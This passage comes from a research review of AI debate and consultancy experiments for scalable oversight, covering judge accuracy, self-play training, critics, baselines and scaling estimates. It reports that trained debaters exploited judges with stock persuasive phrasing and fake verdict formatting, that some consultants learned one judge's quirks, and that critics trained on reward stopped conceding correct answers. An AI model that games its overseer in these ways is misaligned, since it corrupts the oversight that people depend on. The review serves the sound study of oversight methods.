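Debaters became more persuasive, and judge accuracy, averaged over debaters of different strengths, rose from 73% to 78%, but the rise came from training the judge. Radhakrishnan found no strong link between debaters' persuasiveness and the judge's accuracy when comparing debaters of different strengths with the same judge. The result shows that a model can learn to judge debates better from known answers, but not that better debaters make a judge more accurate.

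A judge that saw only the question and the two answers (right-hand column) was right about 67% of the time, far more often than chance, so it had some ability to pick the correct answer without the story. Training did not improve this judge's accuracy on new questions, so the better-trained judge had learned something about evaluating arguments.

Before Radhakrishnan began training the judge alongside the debater, the debater had learned to defend wrong answers by writing that the other answer might appear correct at first glance, but that a closer look favoured its own. This phrasing swayed the judge regardless of the evidence. Winning approval through the judge's errors rather than by being right is called judge exploitation. Training the judge solved the problem, but that required access to the correct answers.

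### Training by self-play

Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters while leaving the judge unchanged. Their debater, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, was much smaller than GPT-4-Turbo. They first trained it to imitate transcripts from Michael and colleagues and from Khan and colleagues, and then had it debate copies of itself. Each debate had two rounds, and in each round the debaters wrote their speeches at the same time.

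At each of the trained side's turns, the model wrote two alternative speeches for the same answer, and the debate continued to the end from each one in a separate branch. Each speech's score was the judge's average confidence in that answer at the end of its branch. Direct preference optimization then adjusted the model to make the higher-scoring speech more likely.

The standard method records only which speech was better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. If *r₁* and *r₂* are the two scores, the target probability of preferring the first speech is:

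P = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(*r₁* − *r₂*)))

Scores of 0.8 and 0.6 give a target of about 80%, while scores of 0.61 and 0.60 give a target just above 50%, so small differences in score have little effect on training.

The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that Arnesen and colleagues had trained on human verdicts from the two earlier studies. The ordinary version was overconfident and agreed with consultants too readily. In preliminary tests, its error rate also rose by ten percentage points when a debater with the wrong answer ended its speech by imitating the format of the judge's verdict. Training on human verdicts removed this weakness.

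After self-play, the debater won 67% of its debates against versions of itself from other stages of training, up from 31% before. Judge accuracy on 433 test questions rose by four percentage points (*p* < 10⁻⁶). The judge never changed, so a better judge cannot explain this rise, whereas it could explain Radhakrishnan's result. Training consultants also made them more convincing, but it did not make the judge more accurate.

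The trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as it had before training. The trained consultant quoted less, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech were repeated from its first. The consultant's skill also carried over less well to another judge. Arnesen and colleagues gave the speeches to GPT-4o, which had no special training as a judge, and compared its preferences with those of their own judge. For different versions of the debater, success rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned what appealed to one judge.

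### How much of the benefit comes from debating

To find out why debate did better, Arnesen and colleagues compared it with ordinary consultancy, which they call single consultancy, and with two variants. In ensembled consultancy, the judge separately evaluates two consultants, one arguing for each answer, and the experimenters average the results. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together, but neither consultant has seen the other's.

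| Format | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side separately | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides together | 75% |
| Debate | Both sides, able to reply | 77% |

Debate's advantage over single consultancy was nine percentage points, and seven remained when the two sides never answered each other. The other two points may not come from rebuttal either, since one-round debates, which allow no replies, did just as well as longer ones. Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that the rebuttals in their transcripts affected the verdicts.

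Their preliminary experiments, which they reported in July 2024, are stronger evidence of this. They compared 16 debaters of varying skill that gave one speech each. The judge was more accurate with more skilled debaters, as Khan and colleagues had found, but accuracy rose almost identically in double consultancy. Overall accuracy was also about the same in the two formats.

This weakens the usual explanation for Khan and colleagues' result. Persuasion may still favour the truth, as they found, but that does not require an exchange of arguments. Two advocates who each find the best evidence for their own side, without reading each other's speeches, might help the judge just as much. Best-of-N selection fits this account because it compares each argument with a dummy reply, so it doesn't directly reward answering the real opponent.

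An opponent may still matter during training. In the later two-round experiment, the judge's accuracy rose as debaters improved but not as consultants did, even when the judge read both consultants together. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that repetition and unsupported claims look worse beside a well-evidenced argument, so training against an opponent would reward them less. This benefit of debate would differ from the one Irving and colleagues proposed, which depends on rebuttal.

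### A judge who cannot see the image

Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, hid a picture from the judge instead of a story. Four models that could process images, each with about 7 billion parameters, answered questions about pictures, charts and diagrams. When two of them disagreed, they debated for two rounds before a judge that could read only text. Each debater defended the answer it had given, so neither had to argue for an answer it had rejected, and both could be wrong.

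Because no program could verify a quotation from an image, each debater wrote a detailed description of the picture, and the judge checked that debater's arguments against the description. This can expose a contradiction, but a debater that consistently describes something that isn't there will pass.

The following figures cover only the questions on which the models disagreed.

| Debater | Its own accuracy | After consultancy | After debate |
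|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |

Verdicts after debate were more accurate than the debaters' own answers, but the benefit was much smaller for the best debater. Qwen2.5-VL gained 5.5 points from debate and 4.9 from consultancy alone. Adhikari and Lapata found that results got worse in both formats when one debater was far more accurate than the other. In such cases it may be better to trust the stronger model.

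The judge also had about 32 billion parameters, over four times as many as the debaters, and was trained to reason step by step. Some of the questions required mathematics or university-level knowledge, so the judge may have solved part of the problem itself once it had a description. The experiment shows that debate can help when the hidden material can't be quoted, but it's a poor model of a weak judge overseeing stronger debaters.

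### When a judge can check only a few claims

Verified quotations and image descriptions let the judge check some of what a debater writes. In an informal experiment in 2026, however, a small amount of checking made verdicts worse.

The experimenter used an AI model to write page-long descriptions of three fictional continents and 106 questions about their history and politics. Because the places were invented, the judge could not know anything about them in advance. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the relevant description and debated, one arguing for the correct answer and the other for a plausible wrong one. The judge was either another copy of that model or a much smaller one with 8 billion parameters. After reading the debate, the judge could ask a third model, which had the description, whether claims were true. This checker was supposed to reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

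| Claims the judge could check | Wrong verdicts, 70B judge | Wrong verdicts, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

Most rows cover 318 debates, so with two checks the larger judge went from about 6 wrong verdicts to 30. The last row covers only 39 debates.

The experimenter read the debates that the judges had got right without checks but wrong with them, and found two main causes. The first was that the checker sometimes wrongly rejected a claim from the honest side, which accounted for about 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes. In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty without dispute. The description said that the government had paid and did not mention a dispute, so the checker should have replied "not addressed". It replied "no", and the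 judge then distrusted a debater whose main point was true.

The other cause was more common with the smaller judge, accounting for about 80% of its new mistakes. The judge would confirm a true but irrelevant claim from the dishonest side, then treat this as support for that side's whole argument. For example, a debater arguing that a blockade ruined a country might correctly state when the blockade began. The judge learns nothing about the country's economy by confirming the date, but doing so can make the debater seem reliable.

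In both cases, the judge drew a conclusion about the whole argument from what it learned about one claim. With only one or two checks, a single error or badly chosen question can outweigh everything else in the debate. More checks give the judge a chance to notice that the first one was misleading. The timing may also have mattered, because the judge made its checks after the debate had ended, when neither debater could object. With verified quotations, the opponent can reply in the next round that a genuine quotation is irrelevant or leaves out the next sentence.

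The experiment is too small to show that limited checking usually does harm. The larger judge was right in 98% of debates without any checks, so checking could do little to improve its accuracy, and a more reliable checker would have prevented some of the errors. But the problem also occurs outside debate. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that when a model reviews another model's work without seeing the source material, its feedback can be worse than no feedback, and the damage accumulates.

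## Showing the judge the whole problem

In a second kind of experiment, the experimenters withhold only the answer, which leaves a capability gap between the debaters and the judge. For example, a judge might read a programming problem and a proposed program, then decide whether the program works.

Showing the judge the whole problem is closer to the situation Irving and colleagues designed debate for. Kenton and colleagues expect very capable AI systems to surpass their overseers in mathematics, logic, creativity and factual knowledge, not only in what they have read. Someone overseeing an AI scientist could open every file it used and still not follow its reasoning. Most experiments of this kind use a weak language model as the judge, but *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes one in which people who could not program judged coding questions.

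Showing the judge the whole problem also makes it harder for debate to beat direct answering, because the judge may solve the problem unaided or already know the answer. Carro and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers therefore need to know what judges believed before a debate, or they may credit the debate with knowledge the judges already had.

### Nine tasks in 2024

Kenton and colleagues compared the two kinds of gap across nine sets of questions, using 128 questions from each. They reduced every question to the correct answer and one randomly chosen wrong one. In three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. Five sets had no article, so the debaters and the judge saw the same material. These five covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, formal logic, school mathematics and graduate-level science. The ninth set used questions with images, which the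 judge could also see.

The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest of the four models in the study. They debated for three rounds, and in each round a debater drafted four arguments and used the one the model rated most persuasive. All four models served as judges. Consultants had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

Debate beat consultancy on all three types of task. It compared less favourably with direct answering, as this table shows for the text-only questions.

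| Judge | Debate against direct answering, article hidden | Debate against direct answering, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Debate clearly beat direct answering only when the experimenters hid an article from the judge. Even then, every judge did better by reading the article than by reading a debate about it. On the image questions, the difference between debate and direct answering was not significant.

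Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma 7B was too weak to benefit much from a debate. Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters, so with nothing hidden from it, it had no disadvantage for debate to reduce. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are therefore the best guide to oversight, and debate gave them a small benefit or none. A *p*-value of 0.037 is weak evidence when it is the only favourable result among four judges.

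One possible reason is that developers tune models to answer questions but rarely to judge debates. If so, some training in judging might be enough to put debate ahead. Radhakrishnan's results with Claude 2 fit this explanation, since training on known answers made the model better at judging debates but no better at answering alone.

The quality of the debaters also mattered less when the judge could see everything. Stronger debaters led to more accurate verdicts when an article was hidden, as Khan and colleagues had found, but made less difference on the other text questions. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges depend less on debaters when they can examine the problem themselves. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict either had no effect on accuracy or reduced it, perhaps because a weak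 judge's own reasoning led it to disregard better reasoning from the debaters.

Kenton and colleagues also looked at what happens when a model argues for the answer it believes. From the sessions they had already run, they selected those in which a consultant, or one of the two debaters, had defended the answer the model gave when asked directly. That answer was correct for 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of those with images.

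In open consultancy, judges were about as likely to believe the consultant when it was wrong as when it was right. In debate, judges were much better at noticing when the model had chosen wrongly, but they also rejected more of its correct choices. Debate therefore did not improve overall accuracy. A judge who always agreed with a consultant that is right 84% of the time would score 84%, but would be useless for training because it would reward the model's mistakes as readily as its correct answers.

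### Judging a single solution

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* is now mainly of historical interest, because its strongest debater is far behind current models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses newer models and harder problems. Its judge decides whether one proposed solution is correct, as it would if its verdict were a training reward, rather than choosing between two answers.

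A proposer first writes a solution. A critic, another copy of the same model, reads it and says why it agrees or disagrees. Each then makes two speeches, with both writing at the same time in each round, and the judge gives its verdict. The comparison is with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends the same solution without a critic.

The design depends partly on finding problems that strong models sometimes get wrong and that have a trustworthy answer key. Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, where hidden tests determine whether a program is correct, and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle requires the solver to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right.

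They measured performance mainly by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions. The next section discusses a dispute over this measure. The table also gives the changes in ordinary accuracy, taken from their post *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026).

| Task | Debater (share solved alone) | Judge (share solved alone) | Debate's gain in macro-F1, in points (95% interval) | Gain in accuracy |
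|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | +7.6 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | +10.8 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | +10.9 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | +1.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | +0.6 |

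Debate helped in the first three pairings and had no detectable effect in the other two, where the experiment could have missed a gain of less than about three to five points.

Where debate helped, it was mostly because judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than in consultancy. They rejected correct solutions about equally often in both. Elasky and colleagues consider accepting wrong solutions the more important error to prevent, because rewarding them reinforces flawed reasoning in the model. Rejecting a correct solution only withholds a reward the model should have received.

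A good critique can work by giving the judge something small and specific to check. Suppose a program should return the second-largest distinct number in a list. The critic might point out that the program returns 5 for the list 5, 5, 3, when the right output is 3. The judge can trace the program on that list, even if it would not have thought to try one with a repeated number. On the puzzles, the critic might name a grid on which the proposer's rule fails.

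Claude Opus 4.5 benefited in a different way. It had too often rejected correct solutions to puzzles it couldn't solve itself. When it saw a critique as well as the solution, its acceptance rate rose by 33 percentage points for correct solutions and 9 points for incorrect ones.

### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check what the critic writes rather than just summarize it.

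The test of the first condition compared the verdicts of a judge that saw only the problem and the solution with the critic's decisions to agree or disagree. The critic was clearly better than the judge in the three successful pairings, slightly worse in the gpt-oss pairing, and only 0.7 points better in the smaller Qwen pairing. In all five pairings, the debater model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage alone was not enough to make a pairing succeed.

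For the second condition, they reviewed samples of the judges' correct verdicts and recorded whether the judge had worked anything out for itself. In the successful pairings, judges had done some of their own work in 88% to 100% of the verdicts, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 82% of its consultancy verdicts but only 31% of its debate verdicts, and Qwen3-4B's rate fell from 67% in consultancy to 53% in debate. These two judges tended to report the critic's opinion as testimony once it had been given.

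The first condition has better support than the second. Both failed together in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show what happens when the judge is diligent but the critic has no advantage, or the reverse. Both conditions could also be signs of general capability, since the three successful pairings used the most capable models. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings.

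Later figures make it less clear that even the diligent judges checked effectively. Elasky and colleagues measured the judges' recall, roughly the share of solutions they labelled correctly, separately for cases where the critic was right and cases where it was wrong.

| Debater and judge | Judge's recall when the critic is right | Judge's recall when the critic is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 88% | 47% |
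| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 90% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 78% | 52% |

Some of this drop is expected because the problems that mislead a critic are probably harder for the judge too. But the largest drop was in the larger Qwen pairing, where debate had helped with code and the judge nearly always showed its own working. So a judge can work through an example and still agree with a mistaken critic. Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges mostly rubber-stamped the critic's opinion, despite instructions to verify it.

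In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 with a critique was also within three points of the critic's own, so a developer who trusted the critic could have used its opinion directly, without a judge. A separate judge is most useful when the critic might be dishonest, but these critics could agree with the proposer and had no reason to mislead anyone. In a comment under the post, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that the method "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a model with extra steps to help it mark answers.

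### A stronger judge or a simpler prompt

If debate works by letting the judge draw on the critic's ability, a better judge should gain less from it. Elasky and colleagues tested this by giving the code transcripts from the larger Qwen pairing to Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters. They also tried a simpler prompt. The original prompt told the judge, among other things, to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through an example before deciding. Some judges had responded by inventing counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes, and rejecting solutions that the proposer and critic both correctly accepted.

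| Judge and prompt | Macro-F1 with consultancy | Macro-F1 with debate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original prompt | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler prompt | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original prompt | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler prompt | 82.0 | 83.9 | 1.9 |

Debate scores hardly changed, while consultancy scores rose by up to 13 points. The last difference in the table is not statistically significant. About half of the original 14-point gain seems to have come from a prompt that made the smaller judge worse at consultancy. Elasky and colleagues consider 7.3 points the more reliable estimate for this pairing.

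They did not rerun the puzzle pairings with the simpler prompt, so those gains could be inflated in the same way. A simpler prompt is not always better, though. It lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores in every format, partly because more of the judge's verdicts were unreadable, and debate still gave that judge no benefit.

### One critique was enough

Elasky and colleagues also gave judges only the solution and the critic's opening statement. In the successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict as after a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases, and their scores were statistically indistinguishable, so rebuttals added nothing measurable. Arnesen and colleagues had likewise found little sign that rebuttals mattered when the gap came from a hidden story. For labelling solutions, a developer could ask for one critique and skip the rest of the debate. The later speeches might still be useful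 in training, which the experiment did not test.

Having a second model do more work doesn't seem to fully explain the benefit. On the code problems, Elasky and colleagues tried two consultants that each wrote and defended their own solution. Compared with a single consultant, this made no significant difference for the larger Qwen pairing and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points for the smaller one.

Arnesen and colleagues found, by contrast, that two separate consultants worked almost as well as a debate. Their consultants defended opposite answers, so the judge always read a case against each answer. Here, both consultants defended their own work and nobody looked for faults. The two results are consistent if the judge mainly needs to see an independent case against an answer, whether or not the two sides reply to each other.

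### The mathematics results

Elasky and colleagues at first left out mathematics because marking only the final answer could misrepresent how well a critic had done. In one pilot debate, the proposer's key claim about a sequence needed a proof, but the critic accepted it without checking. The final number happened to be correct, so marking against the answer key would have counted the critic as right. In another, about sharing sweets among 25 students, the critic said the derivation was sound and the arithmetic had been verified, but the final answer of 300 was wrong.

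Faulty answer keys had also caused trouble in an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a coding benchmark. Judges appeared to accept 90% of wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. Elasky and colleagues traced this to errors in the benchmark. One task asked for a series of dates including both the first and last day, so 1 to 10 January should have given ten dates, but the test required nine. An automated review found problems with 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

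In June 2026 Elasky and colleagues added three mathematics pairings, using over 700 problems from three competition-level collections and correcting many of the labels in one collection. They report that debate now helped in five of eight pairings, including two of the three in mathematics, compared with full consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution. The results are different when debate is compared with a judge that saw only the solution.

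| Debater and judge | Full debate | Solution and critique | Full consultancy | Solution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 69.0 | 70.9 | 53.5 | 64.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 74.6 | 72.7 | 68.2 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 57.5 | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 |

Only the larger Qwen judge clearly did better with a debate than with the solution alone. The gpt-oss judge did about equally well with either, and Qwen3-4B did worse with a full debate. In all three pairings, letting the proposer defend its solution lowered the judge's score by 7 to 11 points. Elasky and colleagues read the transcripts and found that these defences often persuaded judges to accept wrong answers.

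So part of debate's advantage in mathematics came from undoing the harm of a one-sided defence. A developer could avoid that harm by not asking for such a defence. This doesn't apply to the three successful pairings on code and puzzles, where debate beat showing the judge the solution alone by 15 to 19 points, though the code results again depend on the prompt.

### How the size of the gap matters

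In these experiments, judges as capable as the critic had little to gain, and the weakest judges could not make good use of what they read. Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024, when Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro both did worse with debate than alone. Debate seems to help most when the judge is clearly weaker than the debaters but still able to follow them. Its usefulness for overseeing increasingly capable AI systems depends largely on how wide that gap can get.

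Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this with a wider range of models. They had each model judge debates and also argue both sides of debates judged by other models. They measured general ability by the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' responses and choose the better one. On three of the four sets of questions, more capable models were better judges, while more capable debaters neither helped nor hurt the judge. Engels and colleagues expected the second result because any extra skill goes to both sides of a debate.

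They then fitted lines to these results to estimate what would happen with larger gaps. The estimate allows for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. For a total gap of 400 rating points, at which people should prefer the stronger model's responses about 91% of the time, they estimated a 51.7% chance of success. They note that a judge who picks at random succeeds 50% of the time, so debate would be almost worthless at that gap.

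That figure is only a rough guide. The weakest and strongest models in the study were 274 points apart, so the study did not observe a gap as large as 400. Each set had just 20 questions, and the experimenters hid the source text for two of the four sets, so those results mix an information gap with the capability gap.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, which tested very weak judges on very hard questions. They asked two strong models, which they call consultants, to answer expert-level multiple-choice questions independently, and kept 620 cases in which the two disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, answered about 20% of these questions correctly without help.

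In the debate condition, each consultant had to defend its first answer for five turns. In the alternative, disagreement resolution, the consultants tried to find the truth together. At each turn, a consultant identified the point on which the disagreement depended, reconsidered its confidence, and either kept its answer or adopted the other's. The discussion ended when they agreed or after five turns, and then the judge decided.

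| What the judge saw | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two independent arguments | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |

Debate raised accuracy far above what the judges managed alone, but mainly by narrowing the choice to two answers. The judges did no better than a coin toss at choosing between those two. Reading two independent arguments helped them more than reading a debate.

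Jiang and colleagues explain the difference between the formats with an approximate formula:

judge accuracy ≈ P(both consultants end up right) + P(they still disagree) × *q*

Here *q* is the judge's chance of picking the right answer when the consultants disagree. In debate, neither consultant can concede, so the first term is zero and the judge's accuracy is *q*, which falls to one half for a judge with no relevant skill. In disagreement resolution, the consultants agreed in at least 96% of cases, so the judge's skill hardly mattered. GPT-4o-mini accepted their agreed answer more than 99% of the time.

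The result therefore depends almost entirely on the consultants. GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 often settled on the right answer within two turns. GPT-4o was much less steady, and 36% of its recorded moves were from the right answer to the wrong one. On the hardest set of questions, taken from Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy was about 19 points lower with disagreement resolution between GPT-4o and Claude than with two independent arguments.

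Judges would have done better on average by simply accepting the first answer from the stronger consultant in each pair. That answer was right about 65% of the time, compared with 62.1% for disagreement resolution. Similarly, debate added little for the best debater in Adhikari and Lapata's experiment with images.

Collaboration also lost its advantage over debate when judges were stronger. With GPT-4o and Claude as consultants, Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a stronger judge and ranked the three judges on each set of questions by how well they did unaided. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. They suggest that a capable judge can learn from watching two sides attack each other, and misses this when the consultants settle the matter themselves.

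Jiang and colleagues assume that both consultants are honestly looking for the answer. They call agreement on a wrong answer an agreement trap, and warn that it may lead people to trust the result too much. In their experiment, one consultant always started with the right answer, so they could recognize every trap from the answer key. A judge without the key would see only that two strong models agreed, and neither would be arguing that the answer might be wrong.

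## How sides are assigned, what debate is compared with, and how it is scored

Jiang and colleagues found that the weakest judges did better when consultants could change their answers than when each had to keep defending its first one. Rules like this, the choice of what to compare debate with, and the way verdicts are scored can each create or remove an advantage for debate.

### Who argues for what

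In most of the experiments that hide a story from the judge, one debater must argue for something false, whatever it believes. This simulates a dispute in which one AI is lying or mistaken and the judge has no reason in advance to trust either. It also makes the results easy to interpret, because a judge who can only guess will be right half the time.

Judges may catch an assigned falsehood more easily than a real mistake. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that judges were less accurate when a consultant argued for a wrong answer its model would have chosen anyway than when it argued for a wrong answer it had been assigned. They suspect this is because a strong model makes its mistakes on harder questions, while falsehoods are assigned on easy and hard questions alike. If so, experiments with assigned sides make the judge's job easier than it would be with an adviser that is sincerely wrong.

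The same study introduced open debate, in which one debater defends the answer its model prefers and the other must oppose it. This is closer to how a developer might use debate in training, where a model would propose the answer it thinks is right and a copy would attack it. But Kenton and colleagues relabelled existing debates rather than running new ones, so the judge's accuracy in open debate is necessarily almost the same as in ordinary debate. The relabelling only shows how often the judge sided with the debater that had received its preferred answer, when that answer was right and when it was wrong.

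For open consultancy, by contrast, they kept only the sessions in which the consultant had received its preferred answer. This removed most of the sessions in which the consultant argued for a wrong answer, which can raise judge accuracy even if the judge evaluates arguments no better than before.

Elasky and colleagues went further and let the critic choose whether to agree, though it could not switch sides later. This simulates a reviewer who has nothing to gain from finding fault. They chose this design partly to make the comparison with consultancy fairer, because neither format then requires a model to defend a position it rejects.

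The researcher who called this a "scaffolded grader" in a comment under their post objected to the lack of conflict. On this view, scalable oversight needs tests in which one side tries to win against the truth, and anything else only finds better ways to arrange models around a judge. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their format isn't adversarial and said they hoped to train models both in a zero-sum game and in a mixed one, where debaters win or lose points when they disagree and both lose points if they agree on a wrong answer. Their existing results are evidence that a weak judge can use a second opinion, but they hardly test the 2018 conjecture that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, because no debater had to lie.

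A critic's freedom to agree also depends on what it is rewarded for. In their 2026 training experiment, Kenton and colleagues gave some critics an "Honest Broker" prompt, which told them to confirm correct solutions and criticise only errors that affected the answer. But the critics' reward was the share of the judge's votes that did not go to the proposer, so agreeing with a correct solution lowered their reward. They often conceded early in training, but by the end they rarely did, and they behaved like critics told to make the strongest case against the solution. An untrained critic that is free to agree is therefore a poor guide to how a trained one would behave, unless the training also rewards agreement.

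### Consultancy with an assigned side

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in something like a consultancy, which makes consultancy a natural comparison for debate. The usual version is less realistic, though, because experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, and few people would keep using an adviser who was wrong that often.

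Suppose a judge believes the consultant 80% of the time, whichever side it takes. When the consultant is right, the judge is right 80% of the time. When the consultant is wrong, the judge is right only 20% of the time. The average is 50%, the same as guessing. More generally, if the judge believes a right consultant with probability *a* and a wrong one with probability *b*:

judge accuracy = ½*a* + ½(1 − *b*) = ½ + ½(*a* − *b*)

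Trust cancels out of this formula, leaving only the judge's ability to tell right consultants from wrong ones. In open consultancy, trust doesn't cancel, because the consultant is usually right. The next table compares three imaginary judges. Its right-hand column assumes a consultant that chooses correctly 84% of the time, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did on text questions with nothing hidden in the 2024 study.

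| How often the judge believes the consultant | Accuracy, side assigned by coin toss | Accuracy, consultant chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, whichever side it takes | 50% | 70% |
| Always | 50% | 84% |
| 90% when it is right, 60% when it is wrong | 65% | 82% |

Only the last judge notices any mistakes. That judge scores clearly higher than the others when sides are assigned, but in open consultancy the judge who believes everything scores slightly higher. Each comparison is therefore seriously flawed, because assigned sides handicap the consultant and open consultancy can give the highest score to a judge who does no supervising.

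### Is consultancy too weak a comparison?

Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argued that researchers should stop using the version that assigns the AI a side, because an untrusted AI can be more useful when it chooses its own. In the training method Roger had in mind, the model picks an answer and argues for it, and its reward is the judge's confidence in that answer. After training, the developer uses the model's answers without consulting the judge again. If right answers are easier to argue for than wrong ones, a model trained to be convincing has to pick right answers, even if it would otherwise mislead.

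Roger also argued that this could beat debate when the judge is erratic. Suppose the judge rates arguments for the right answer at 55 points on average and arguments for the wrong answer at 50, but each rating varies randomly with a standard deviation of 50. A judge who compares one argument from each side will prefer the right one only about 53% of the time. A model that knows the averages but can't predict the random part will argue for the right answer every time, because those arguments get slightly higher ratings on average. Training would in effect average out the judge's errors, which a single debate cannot do.

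The example assumes that the judge's errors are independent and unpredictable, and that reading two arguments side by side doesn't change how convincing either one is. Roger called these assumptions somewhat unrealistic. Khan, who led the 2024 experiments with GPT-4-Turbo, disputed the last one in a comment under the post. A consultant could write a plausible proof that √3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert might accept each one when reading it alone, whereas in a debate only one can win. Khan saw no reason to expect the truth to be more convincing in consultancy, and if it isn't, a scheming model that chooses its own side will mislead the judge at every opportunity. Roger replied that open consultancy would probably work less well than debate for very capable AIs, but that experiments would be needed to find out when this starts to matter.

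Kenton and colleagues (2024) give the main argument for assigning sides. Their consultancy simulates the worst case of training on human feedback, in which the judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones. An adviser trained to persuade such a judge gains nothing by being right, so the experimenters don't assume it will be. Today's models are often right because developers have trained them on questions with known answers, and letting them choose their side would make that accuracy look like a success of the oversight method.

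A researcher who had worked on the earlier human experiments commented under Roger's post that starting every format at 50%, instead of at the accuracy people would get by deferring to the model, makes it easier to see how much the judge learns from each one. The researcher had never meant assigned consultancy as a practical way to get answers, and said the fair comparison for open consultancy is a model trained by debate, which would also choose its own answers. Roger accepted that the assigned version made sense as a "debugging baseline" for people trying to make debate work.

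Even so, beating assigned consultancy is a modest achievement. Kenton and colleagues conceded that it is probably a weak comparison. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that such a win means only that hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half the time.

The dispute also exposed a mistake in the 2024 study. Roger noticed, in a comment on the study, that judges weaker than Gemini 1.5 Pro would have scored higher by trusting the open consultant. Kenton and colleagues checked their code and found that they had selected sessions by the weak judge's preferred answers instead of the consultant's. Correcting this changed only which existing sessions they counted, but it made open consultancy with weak judges about as accurate as the strong model answering alone, and more accurate than open debate. The published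 study reports the corrected figures.

Assigned consultancy seems a reasonable way to test whether an opponent helps a judge who can't assume the adviser is honest. It can't show that debate would improve on current practice, because current models choose what to say and are usually right. For this reason, *Confirmation bias* (2025), which studies how people misjudge AI advice, starts from open consultancy and tests the effect of adding a safeguard. Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiment with a chat assistant was also a kind of open consultancy. People using the assistant did better than the assistant alone, so deferring to a consultant is not always a judge's best option.

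### Two consultants, or none

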